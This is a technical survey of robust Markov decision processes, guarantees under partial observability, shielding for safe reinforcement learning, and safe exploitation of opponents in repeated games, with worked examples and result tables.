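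One strategy *strictly dominates* another if its expected return is at least as high under every model in the set and higher under at least one. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy strictly dominates it. The aim is to find a best-effort strategy that also has the best robust return.

In their example, the controller starts in a state with no reward and has two actions for reaching a state with a reward of 1 per step. The first succeeds with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. After each step in the rewarding state, the controller returns to the start with probability ½. At ξ = 0 neither action can succeed, so every strategy has a robust return of zero. But with γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.25, always taking the first action returns 2.9 and always taking the second returns 4.5. The second is better for every positive ξ, and always taking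 it is the only best-effort strategy.

The algorithm for s-rectangular sets narrows down the candidates in stages, and stops as soon as one is left:

1. Find the strategies with the best robust return.
2. Among these, keep those with the highest return under the most favourable model.
3. Keep those whose return rises fastest as the model moves from the worst case towards the most favourable one.
4. Keep those whose return falls most slowly as the model moves back from the most favourable case. Return any that remain.

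If only one strategy survives the first stage, no other strategy can strictly dominate it. A dominating strategy would do at least as well under every model, so it would also have the best robust return and would have survived too. The same reasoning applies to the second stage. It also applies if the designer breaks ties by the nominal return instead, as long as the nominal model is in the set and only one of the tied strategies has the highest nominal return.

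Abate and colleagues tested the method on grids where an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. The agent has two actions for each direction. One has a fixed chance of slipping, and the other's chance may be lower but is never higher. The standard tool PRISM treats the two as equal, and its choice depends heavily on which one the input file lists first. The table shows results for a grid with 10,000 states.

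| States where the file lists the better action first | PRISM chooses it | PRISM with stage 2 chooses it | Time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 100% | 48.9, then 54.4 |
| About half | 39.3% | 100% | 54.9, then 61.2 |
| All | 85.4% | 100% | 51.0, then 56.5 |

On an s-rectangular version with 900 states, adding the second stage raised the running time from about 163 to 274 seconds. With the third stage instead, the run took 172 seconds and also found the better action everywhere.

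Best effort does not improve the nominal return in the machine example. Always running slowly is the only strategy with a robust return of 80, so the algorithm selects it, and its nominal return is also 80. To get a higher nominal return, the designer has to accept a lower robust return.

### One choice or a new one at every step

The adversary might choose a model once, before the first step, or choose again at every step. Grand-Clément shows the difference with an example that works like a choice between two levers. The controller pulls one lever every second step. The adversary decides which lever gives a reward of 1 on the next step, and the other gives nothing.

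| What the adversary may choose | Best strategy | Robust return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The good lever, once | Toss a coin, then use what the first pull shows | 4.29 |
| The good lever, before every pull | Toss a coin every time | 2.37 |
| Once, any chance that the first lever works (the second works otherwise) | Toss a coin every time | 2.37 |

If the adversary must commit to one lever, a single pull reveals which one it chose, and the controller never pulls the wrong lever again. If the adversary can choose again before each pull, the controller learns nothing useful from earlier pulls. The last row shows that learning can also fail against an adversary that commits, because the adversary can give both levers a chance of ½, which leaves nothing to learn.

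The last row is an instance of a general theorem. For convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that a memoryless strategy achieves the best robust return, and that this return is the same whether the adversary chooses once or repeatedly. For (s, a)-rectangular sets, the same holds without convexity. The controller can still gain from learning when the true model is better than the worst one, but the robust return does not include that gain.

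The right assumption depends on the source of the uncertainty. A manufacturer's unknown defect rate may be fixed, so modelling it as chosen once is reasonable. Wind and wear change over time, so a designer who treats them as fixed may overestimate how long the controller's past observations remain valid.

### Sets that are not rectangular

Suppose a drone flies to a customer and back. A flight takes 30 minutes against the wind and 20 minutes with it. If the chance of a west wind is w for both flights, the outward flight takes 20 + 10w minutes on average and the return flight takes 30 − 10w. The total is 50 minutes, whatever w is. A rectangular set ignores the fact that w is the same for both flights. It lets the adversary choose w = 1 for the outward flight and w = 0 for the return, so the robust estimate is 60 minutes, ten more than any single value of w could produce.

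Keeping such links makes the problem much harder. Without rectangularity, the adversary can no longer minimise state by state, and the robust Bellman equation may give the wrong answer. The best strategy may need memory and may depend on the probability distribution over starting states. Even calculating the robust return of a given strategy is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément gives a proof based on whether a network has a tour that visits every node exactly once and returns to the start. In the robust MDP, only the starting node gives a reward, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along the links. The probabilities of entering each node must add up to 1, so the adversary cannot choose the probabilities of leaving each node independently. It minimises the return by keeping the run away from the starting node for as long as possible. With n nodes, it can reduce the return to 1/(1 −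 γⁿ) exactly when such a tour exists.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that finding the best strategy is strongly NP-hard, even for convex sets. This means the problem stays hard when the numbers in the input are small, and a pseudo-polynomial algorithm like the one for deadlines would imply that P equals NP.

A more powerful adversary can make the problem easier. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary chooses new probabilities at every step after seeing the current state, every uncertainty set is equivalent to the smallest s-rectangular set containing it. The controller then has an optimal memoryless strategy. For the drone, assuming such an adversary would mean accepting the estimate of 60 minutes.

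### Robust long-run averages

Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* that the robust discounted return, suitably scaled, approaches the robust long-run average as the discount factor γ tends to 1. Much of the newer work is about when the average can be found directly by solving an equation.

Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study s-rectangular sets and the equation

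u(s) + α = max over the controller's choices of min over the adversary's choices of E[r + u(s′)],

where α is the long-run average and u(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s. If the equation has a solution, α is the best average that the controller can guarantee against an adversary with unlimited memory, and a memoryless strategy is optimal. An adversary that chooses only once may be weaker. Suppose each side can always steer the run between any two states, whatever memoryless strategy the other uses. Against an adversary that commits, the best guaranteed average then comes from the same equation with the maximum and minimum swapped. For the levers, the original equation gives ¼ per step and the swapped one gives ½, and only a controller with memory can get the higher figure.

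That equation has a single α, so it does not cover cases where the average depends on the starting state. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) builds on earlier results to show that, for (s, a)-rectangular sets, one deterministic memoryless strategy is optimal from every starting state. For any tolerance, there is also a number of steps after which the strategy's expected average is never more than that tolerance below the guaranteed value, whatever the adversary does.

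Wang and Atia also point out that the guaranteed average can depend heavily on whether the set of possible probabilities includes zero. Suppose a controller earns nothing until it escapes from a state, and 1 per step from then on. Its long-run average is 1 if its chance of escape is at least one in a million per step, but the guaranteed average is 0 if that chance may be zero.

For sets that are not rectangular, Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes*, do without a Bellman equation by letting the controller learn. The adversary commits to one model. *Regret* is the total reward the controller loses relative to the best long-run average for that model. If a strategy's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, uniformly over all models in the set, its expected loss per step tends to zero. Wang and Si prove that every such strategy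 is optimal for the robust average.

Learning strategies of this kind exist if, roughly, the controller can recover from early mistakes under every model. There is no such strategy when the controller must first choose irreversibly between two doors and the adversary decides which one leads to the reward.

Even when learning works, it can lose a lot of reward at first because the controller has to keep exploring. Wang and Si therefore propose a strategy in which the controller starts by assuming the worst model and playing the best memoryless strategy for it. The controller also tests statistically whether the observations fit that model, and switches to learning if they do not. The strategy runs in stages of growing length, with false alarms becoming rarer. Its expected total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below the robust average, however long it runs, whereas the possible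 shortfall for ordinary learning strategies keeps growing.

### Whether the set is arbitrary

A robust guarantee holds only for the set of models someone has chosen, and Xu and Mannor complain that this choice is "often based on some ad-hoc criterion". In the machine example, running fast has the better robust return if the highest possible p is 0.25, but running slowly does if it is 0.3. An engineer who picked either number for convenience has in effect picked the strategy too, and the calculation only makes that choice look rigorous.

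The main reply is to derive the set from data. Suppose a procedure produces a set that contains the true model with probability 95%. Whenever the set contains the true model, the strategy's true expected return is at least its robust return, which is its lowest expected return across the models in the set. The guarantee therefore holds with probability at least 95%, as Grand-Clément notes. It holds even though the strategy depends on the same data.

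Suppose an engineer has observed ten breakdowns in 100 fast periods. By Hoeffding's inequality, the engineer can be 95% confident that p is at most 0.1 + 0.122 = 0.222. Running fast then has a robust return of 83.3, which is better than running slowly. With two breakdowns in 20 periods, the observed rate is the same, but the smaller sample makes the uncertainty set larger and raises the limit on p to 0.374. The robust return of running fast falls to 74.8, so the controller should run slowly.

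This still leaves some arbitrariness, because someone has to choose the confidence level. With the 100 observations, the better choice changes from running fast at 99% confidence to running slowly at 99.9%. Xu and Mannor's *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses several nested sets at once, each with its own confidence level, so that the result does not depend on a single cut-off.

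Larger models also need wider intervals. If a model has 1,000 uncertain probabilities and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, a simple method is to require 99.995% for each one. With Hoeffding's inequality, this makes every margin about 1.8 times as wide. A joint confidence region can be smaller because it excludes combinations in which every estimate is badly wrong in the same direction. But Wang and Si point out that such regions are not rectangular, so using one makes the optimisation problem harder.

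Confidence sets are least useful for events that have never happened. If the swing bridge on the commuter's cycle path has stayed closed on 1,000 mornings, the 95% upper limit on its chance of opening is about 0.3%, assuming the mornings are independent and the chance is constant. An opening adds 20 minutes, so the robust average for the bicycle rises by only 0.06 minutes, which does not protect a commuter who must never be late.

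## Acting with hidden states or an unknown model

The commuter always knows whether the train has left, but many controllers cannot always tell which state they are in. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes this situation as an MDP in which the controller sees an observation after each move, and different states can produce the same observation.

A controller can summarise what it knows as a *belief*, which gives each state a probability based on the actions and observations so far. The belief is all the controller needs to maximise an average. A guarantee depends only on the belief's *support*, the set of states with positive probability, because it has to hold for every state the system could be in, however unlikely.

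### A robot that cannot see the ore

Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, solve the problem of maximising the average while guaranteeing a worst case for discounted rewards. Their example is a robot that earns 100 for mining ore. The ore is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 otherwise, and the robot cannot see which. It has a mining mode for each type, which always works on the right type and ends in disaster on the wrong one. A safe mode works with probability 0.6 on either type and does no harm if it fails. The robot can also spend one step using a sensor that identifies the type. Each step halves the value of the reward, so mining the ore at the first attempt is worth 50.

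| Plan | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 mode at once | 45 | 0 |
| Sensor, then the right mode | 25 | 25 |
| Safe mode once, then sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| Safe mode up to twice, then sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Safe mode up to three times, then sensor | 37.4 | 3.125 |
| Safe mode until it works | 37.5 | 0 |

If every run must pay at least 5, the best plan is to try the safe mode twice and then use the sensor.

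The robot cannot follow this plan using its belief alone. The safe mode fails equally often on both types, so the belief stays at 0.9 and 0.1 after any number of failures, yet the robot should try again after one failure and use the sensor after two. It must also track how much reward it still needs. Valued at the current step, this amount starts at 5 and doubles with each failure, to 10, 20 and then 40. Using the sensor guarantees 25 from any of these points, so the robot can risk a second failure, which raises the amount to 20, but not a third, which raises it to 40.

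This is another form of the deadline test and works for a similar reason. Later rewards count for less and less, so any run whose total reward is below the threshold is, after finitely many steps, too far behind to recover. A list of allowed actions therefore excludes every such run without excluding any safe strategy.

### Computing the guarantee before planning

To find the allowed actions, Chatterjee and colleagues compute the best payoff x(B) that the controller can guarantee from each support B:

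x(B) = max over actions a of min over observations o of [ r(B, a) + γ · x(B′) ],

where B′ is the support after action a and observation o. These are the equations of a two-player game whose states are supports. The method assumes that the controller can observe its rewards. Without this assumption, computing the values exactly is at least as hard as a problem in automata theory that was open when the paper appeared.

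An algorithm can start with every x(B) at zero and apply the equations repeatedly. If no reward is negative, the estimates never exceed the true values, so a designer can stop early and still have a valid but more cautious guarantee. A POMDP with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, but often far fewer can occur.

The second half of the method raises the average. POMCP, a standard planner, runs a Monte Carlo tree search from a sample of states that represents the current belief. Chatterjee and colleagues restrict it to allowed actions, both in the simulations and in reality. Their version also tracks the support exactly, separately from the sample. If the sample loses an unlikely state, the average may suffer, but the guarantee still covers that state.

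In RockSample, a standard test problem, the average payoff stayed near 15.7 for thresholds up to 6 and fell to 11.3 for thresholds above 6.5. In Hallway, where a robot crosses a grid with traps, guaranteeing a payoff of 5,150 lowered the average by 14%, from about 7,137 to 6,161. Preparation took 184 seconds for the largest RockSample problem (10,207 states) and two seconds for the largest Hallway problem (2,039 states). Each decision then took about a second.

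The guarantee depends heavily on perfect sensors. If the mining robot's sensor were wrong once in 1,000 readings, its readings could never rule out either type. Neither type-specific mode would be safe, and the safe mode might keep failing for ever. The best guarantee would therefore drop from 25 to 0, although the average would barely change.

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) requires only that the payoff reach the threshold with a given probability. With a threshold of 5 and a probability of 0.9, the robot could use the type-1 mode immediately and average 45.

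### Learning under a hard condition

A controller may see every state and still not know the transition probabilities. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, ask how high a mean payoff it can achieve if it must satisfy a parity condition while it learns. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound, π_min, on their probabilities. The controller learns the actual probabilities and the rewards as it acts.

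If the hard condition is only to avoid bad states, the controller can learn freely among the safe moves. The schedulers of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues can do this given the deadlines and the possible running times, but not their probabilities. A parity condition, like mean payoff, has no such set of safe moves.

One of Křetínský and colleagues' examples is like a machine that must finish infinitely many jobs. A reliable method always finishes the job and earns a reward of 0.5 per attempt. A fast method earns 1 if it finishes and nothing otherwise, but its chance of finishing is unknown.

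1. Try both methods often enough to estimate what they earn.
2. If the fast method looks no better, use the reliable one for ever.
3. Otherwise, use the fast method in longer and longer episodes. If an episode ends without a finished job, switch to the reliable method for ever.

Every run finishes infinitely many jobs, whatever the true probability is. Suppose the fast method works with probability 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it looks no better than the reliable one after 200 trials is at most 1.8%. If the episodes start at ten attempts and grow by one each time, the chance of ever switching is 0.4¹⁰ + 0.4¹¹ + …, or about 0.02%. The controller therefore has at least a 98% chance of earning 0.6 per attempt in the long run.

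In general, the controller keeps alternating between exploring at random and playing the best strategy for its current estimates. It monitors the parity condition, with a safe strategy to fall back on. The table shows what Křetínský and colleagues can guarantee within one end-component, for any small ε and δ. A component is *good* if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the parity condition.

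| Parity condition | Memory | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ |
| None | Infinite | The best, with probability one |
| Almost surely | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ |
| Almost surely, good component | Infinite | The best, with probability one |
| Surely, good component | Infinite | The best, with probability 1 − δ |
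| Surely, any component | Infinite | Within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ |

(Where there is a condition, "the best" means the best value compatible with it.)

Křetínský and colleagues prove that these guarantees cannot be improved in general. A controller with finite memory can learn only from a limited sample, which always has some chance of being misleading. With a sure condition, even perfect learning would leave a small chance of using the fallback. Components that are not good create a further problem. Suppose a corridor connects two workshops, and the controller may cross it only finitely often. The controller must eventually commit to one workshop, and by then it might be wrong about which pays more.

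These results describe behaviour in the limit, and learning can be very slow. The proof uses estimates accurate to within επ_min/(24n), where n is the number of states. With ten states and ε = π_min = 0.1, this is about 0.00004, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sample size of about a billion for estimating a single probability with 95% confidence. A real controller may need far fewer samples, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

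### Filtering a learner's moves

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Along the way, it tries bad actions as well as good ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues prevent dangerous actions with a *shield*, a filter that the designer computes in advance from a two-player game. They adapted the idea from earlier work by Bloem and others on enforcing rules in running systems.

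One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank may lose 3 litres before it can open again, so the shield blocks closing it when the tank holds less than 4 litres. The shield allows all other actions. The game used to compute it has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

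A shield can either list the safe actions before the learner chooses, or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe. Either way, the learner faces an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions, so the usual convergence proofs for learning still apply, provided that the learner can also observe the shield's memory. This is the deadline algorithm's approach with learning in place of the final calculation, so the learner can still find the best safe strategy if the list of safe actions is correct.

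Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded learners broke no safety rules and earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones. In the driving test, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training.

Some shields must remember past states. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study limits on how fast a quantity may change, how fast that rate may change, and so on. A shield can enforce a limit of order k by storing k past states, and they prove that it cannot do so with less memory.

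Deleting moves cannot enforce a condition such as "return to the charger infinitely often". Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce such conditions by adjusting the probabilities of a trained strategy. Each time the robot passes the turning to the charger without taking it, the shield slightly raises the probability of taking it next time, until the robot is certain to take it. If the original strategy almost never takes the turning, the robot takes it about once every 14 visits with increases of 0.01, and about once every 127 visits with increases of 0.0001. If the robot can always get back from a detour, small enough increases bring the expected reward as close as one likes to its value without the shield.

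### Reward and violations in recent experiments

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) reports rewards and violations for *Seaquest*. It compares shielded learners, which all use the standard learning algorithm PPO, with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods that discourage violations during training but cannot rule them out. The table gives training results averaged over five runs of ten million steps each.

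| Method | Reward | Oxygen rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 142 | 19% |
| PPO, hand-written shield | 377 | 100% |
| PPO, shield computed from the game | 224 | 100% |
| CPO | 20 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 100% |

Here the guarantee raised the reward, presumably because a submarine that runs out of oxygen earns no further reward. The submarine earned less with the computed shield than with the hand-written one, possibly because the computed shield must also keep certain depths within reach so that the submarine can collect divers. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian satisfied the rule by being so cautious that they earned very little.

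*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern with a weaker guarantee that limits the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and reached an expected reward of 1 or almost 1 in two versions of a grid world and two of a bridge-crossing task. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to stay within the limit but did not optimise the reward in any task. However, the shield slowed learning, especially in the bridge tasks, where plain PPO converged immediately.

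A shield computed against an adversary can also make learning easier. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent must reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shield already blocks the moves that would let the opponent win, so the agent can concentrate on reaching the goal.

### Shields built from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields when the probabilities are unknown but a simulator is available. It uses samples to compute an uncertainty set that contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence. The shield then limits the chance of a violation under the worst model in that set.

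This shield has to store a *violation budget*, the probability of violation it can still allow. Suppose the budget is 5%, and an action leads with equal probability to a state with no risk or to one where the controller cannot get the risk below 8%. The shield can allow the action, because the average risk can be as low as 4%. If the run reaches the risky state, the budget can rise to 10%, because averaging that with 0% for the safe state gives 5%.

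Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested three kinds of task, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were few. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and their rewards approached those of a shield given the true probabilities as the number of samples increased. With too few samples, the uncertainty set was sometimes so large that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence. The evidence for safety therefore comes mainly from the proof.

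Sampling cannot prove that a move is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows the graph or that every possible move has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is one in a million, their method needs about 3.7 million mornings without an opening, or 10,000 years, to conclude that the commuter's swing bridge never opens.

### When a move is missing from the list

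Alshiekh and colleagues deliberately offer no protection when the environment makes a move that their model rules out. Their game counts such a move as a win for the controller, because otherwise an environment free to do anything could always win and no shield would exist. But the real tank can keep filling after such a move. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second instead of 2, and a learner opens the valve at 93 litres, the tank may hold 102 litres three seconds later.

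A good shield is particularly vulnerable to such errors because it interferes as little as possible. It lets the learner go right up to the limit of what is safe according to the model, and a small error in the model may put that limit in the wrong place.

Georgescu and colleagues tested this by changing *Seaquest* after training so that oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level. The hand-written shield then kept the submarine safe in only 1% of episodes, and the computed shield in none. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian still obeyed the rule in every episode, because they had stayed far from the limit.

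Caution did not help in their other test, where a controller pumps water out of a mine. The pump must run after high water and stay off after methane appears, and the shield's model assumes that the two never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules. Georgescu and colleagues address this with a monitor that detects the broken assumption, corrects it and computes a new shield while the system runs. If no shield can meet all the rules, the program weakens a rule as little as possible. In the mine, the weakened rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane.

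| Method, after the change | Reward | Kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Deep Q-learning, original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Deep Q-learning, shield with automatic repair | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

With the repaired shield, the learner scored about 93 points lower than with no shield, but still did much better than a fixed controller. In *Seaquest*, automatic repair also restored full compliance, with an average reward of 59, compared with about 20 for CPO.

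The 100% refers to the weakened rules, so a mine where methane persists could flood without breaking them. Georgescu and colleagues therefore add an assumption that the methane keeps clearing for long enough to pump. Repair also begins only after the unexpected move, which is soon enough if the first surprise is survivable but too late for a commuter who learns about the swing bridge by finding it open.

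Other remedies try to prepare for surprises, and the simplest is to put more moves in the model than the designer expects. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) used a conservative model for shields in a driving simulator, which was enough to enforce the safety rule in the experiments. But such a model needs tuning for each application, and extra caution reduces performance. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) likewise uses a graph that contains every real move and possibly others, for a controller that cannot see its state. The guarantee still holds when the graph has extra moves, although they can reduce reward.

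A designer who knows the form of the environment's behaviour but not its exact numbers can treat those numbers as parameters. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) does this by combining a general safety proof with estimates made during operation. For the tank, the shield could start by allowing for an inflow of 4 litres per second and become less restrictive as measurements narrowed the range of possible inflows. The guarantee still requires the environment to fit the general form, so it would not cover a leak that the model omitted.

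*Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) describes a different approach by Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, who add occasional disturbances to the game and look for a strategy that survives as many of them as possible. Suppose a surge can add 5 litres to the tank at once. A controller that keeps the level at 94 litres or below survives one surge, and one that keeps it at 89 or below survives two. For many kinds of condition, computing such a strategy takes only polynomially more work than solving the ordinary game. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) treats the disturbances as accidents instead of an adversary's moves. This suits rare faults, where assuming an unlimited number of them would leave no safe strategy.

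Some methods also learn the safety model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as its estimate of the MDP improves. *RECREG* (2026) can do without a model by learning a backup strategy and an estimate of how safe each situation is. These methods need less knowledge at the start, but they protect least early on, when the learner has little experience. *ProSh* (2025) states that its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its learned risk estimate. If the first failure would be unacceptable, a learned shield is therefore a poor substitute for a list of moves, unless it is learned in a simulator that includes the dangerous moves.

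## Repeated play against an opponent who may be predictable

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each throw with probability ⅓ breaks even on average against anyone, including an opponent who always throws rock. Against that opponent, a player who switches to paper wins every round until the opponent notices and switches to scissors, and then loses every round.

Here, another player replaces the environment in the combined requirement. The nominal model describes the opponent's habits, and the adversary is the same opponent if the model is wrong. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one player gains what the other loses. Its *value* v is the highest average payoff per round the controller can guarantee, and an *equilibrium strategy* guarantees it. A *best response* earns the most against a given opponent. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how far below v an opponent can push the strategy's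 average payoff.

Over T rounds, a strategy is *safe* if its expected total is at least Tv against every opponent, including one that knows the strategy and adapts to it. This is weaker than guaranteeing a threshold on every run, because the expectation averages over the controller's own random choices, and even an equilibrium player can lose every round through bad luck.

### Gifts

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only safe strategy is to play the equilibrium in every round. Suppose a strategy first departs from it in round five. Until then its expected total is zero, whatever the opponent does. In round five the opponent can choose the throw that does best against the uneven mix, then throw uniformly at random for the rest of the game, so the controller's expected gain from the later rounds is zero. The expected total is therefore negative. So no safe strategy can make an expected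 profit, even against an opponent who throws only rock.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, identified which games allow safe exploitation. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, restate the result using the term *gift* for an opponent's strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the controller. If the opponent plays a gift, the controller can earn more than v without risk. Apart from trivial games in which every strategy is an equilibrium strategy, safe alternatives to repeated equilibrium play exist exactly when the opponent has a gift strategy available. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw does equally well against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors.

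### Risking what the opponent has given away

Suppose a win is worth 12 points and the opponent has a fourth option, to hesitate, which voids the round and makes the opponent lose 2 points. The value of the game is still zero, but the opponent makes a gift whenever it hesitates.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's main rule is to risk only what has been won in expectation. The controller keeps a balance k, which starts at zero, and does two things in each round:

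1. Among the strategies with exploitability at most k, play the one that earns the most against the model.
2. When the opponent has moved, add the average payoff of the chosen mix against that move, minus v, to the balance.

In the table, the controller's model is that the opponent throws rock, and the controller stubbornly keeps this model when the opponent changes.

| Round | Balance before | Rock, paper, scissors | Opponent | Change in balance |
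|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Rock | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Hesitates | +2 |
| 3 | 2 | ⅓, ½, ⅙ | Rock | +4 |
| 4 | 6 | ¼, ¾, 0 | Rock | +9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0, 1, 0 | Rock | +12 |
| 6 | 27 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −12 |
| 7 | 15 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −12 |
| 8 | 3 | ⅓, 7/12, 1/12 | Scissors | −3 |
| 9 | 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | | |

The balance cannot fall below zero, because a strategy with exploitability k loses at most k on average. The expected total exceeds Tv by the expected final balance, so the rule is safe however bad the model is. Here, because its model was bad, the controller lost the 2 points that an equilibrium player would have kept. If the opponent had kept throwing rock, the controller would have earned 12 points in every round from the fifth onwards.

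The repeated game has only one state, so the controller's memory holds only the balance and whatever its model needs. A memoryless controller has no record of whether it has anything to risk, so it must play the even mix for ever. In a mean-payoff game, the controller could gamble first and recover the loss with safe rounds later. Here it has to build up a balance before it gambles, because safe rounds earn nothing against a careful opponent and so can't be relied on to recover a loss.

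The balance must record average payoffs rather than the results of actual throws, because a controller that risks points it won by luck can lose on average. Suppose it throws at random in the first round and wins 12 points with probability ⅓. If it wins, it risks those points by throwing paper in the next round, and an opponent who expects this throws scissors and takes them back. If it draws or loses the first round, it keeps throwing at random and breaks even on average from then on. Across a first-round win, draw and loss, its expected total is ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−12) = −4.

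In poker, the controller sees how the opponent acted only in the situations that arose. The version Jeary and Turrini describe assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in all the others, so it adds to the balance only gifts the controller can be sure of. They also describe a rule under which the controller plays the equilibrium until the balance covers a full best response. In the example, that would take six hesitations instead of one.

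The controller does not need gifts if it may lose any positive amount in total. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with a starting balance of 1 point and an opponent who throws only rock, the balance grows to 3, then 9, then 19.5, after which the controller can throw paper every time. An older rule by McCracken and Bowling adds a little credit every round, for example 1/t points in round t. This credit totals about 7.5 points after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million. The permitted loss per round tends to zero, but the permitted total keeps growing, so the rule is safe only on average over the long run.

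These rules require the value of the game, v, which is impractical to compute for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, and programs play approximate equilibria. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with the worst-case payoff of whatever fixed strategy the program already has. This lowers the guarantee but makes gifts more common. If the fixed strategy throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, its worst-case payoff is −1.2 points per round, against an opponent who always throws paper. Against an opponent who throws only rock, it averages 0, so that opponent gives away 1.2 points per round by the new measure.

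### An opponent who follows the model some of the time

A controller may also accept some exploitability in every round and try to get the most for it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, do this by changing the game. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise it is free to do anything. The controller cannot see which is the case. Its equilibrium strategy in this modified game is a *restricted Nash response*. It maximises

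p × payoff against the model + (1 − p) × worst-case payoff,

which has the same form as the weighted sum that Xu and Mannor use for robust MDPs.

For ordinary rock-paper-scissors at 12 points a win, with a model that always throws rock, there are three cases.

| p | Rock, paper, scissors | Earned against rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 8 | 4 |
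| Above ⅔ | 0, 1, 0 | 12 | 12 |

Accepting the first 4 points of exploitability raises profit by 8 points, and accepting the next 8 raises it by only 4 more. A controller that played the even mix two-thirds of the time and the full best response otherwise would also have an exploitability of 4 but would earn only 4 against rock.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted response does unless it is also more exploitable. Let ε be the exploitability of a restricted response with p between 0 and 1. The free part of the opponent does as much damage as it can, so it holds the restricted response to v − ε. An alternative with exploitability at most ε gets at least v − ε against the same free part. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better in the modified game, so the restricted response would not be an equilibrium strategy there.

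They tested this in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states. They computed the strategies in a simplified version with 6.45 × 10⁹ states and then played them in the full game. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. For each target program, they chose p so that the response's exploitability was close to 100.

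| Target | Best response: against target | Average of all eight | Restricted response: against target | Average of all eight | Near-equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
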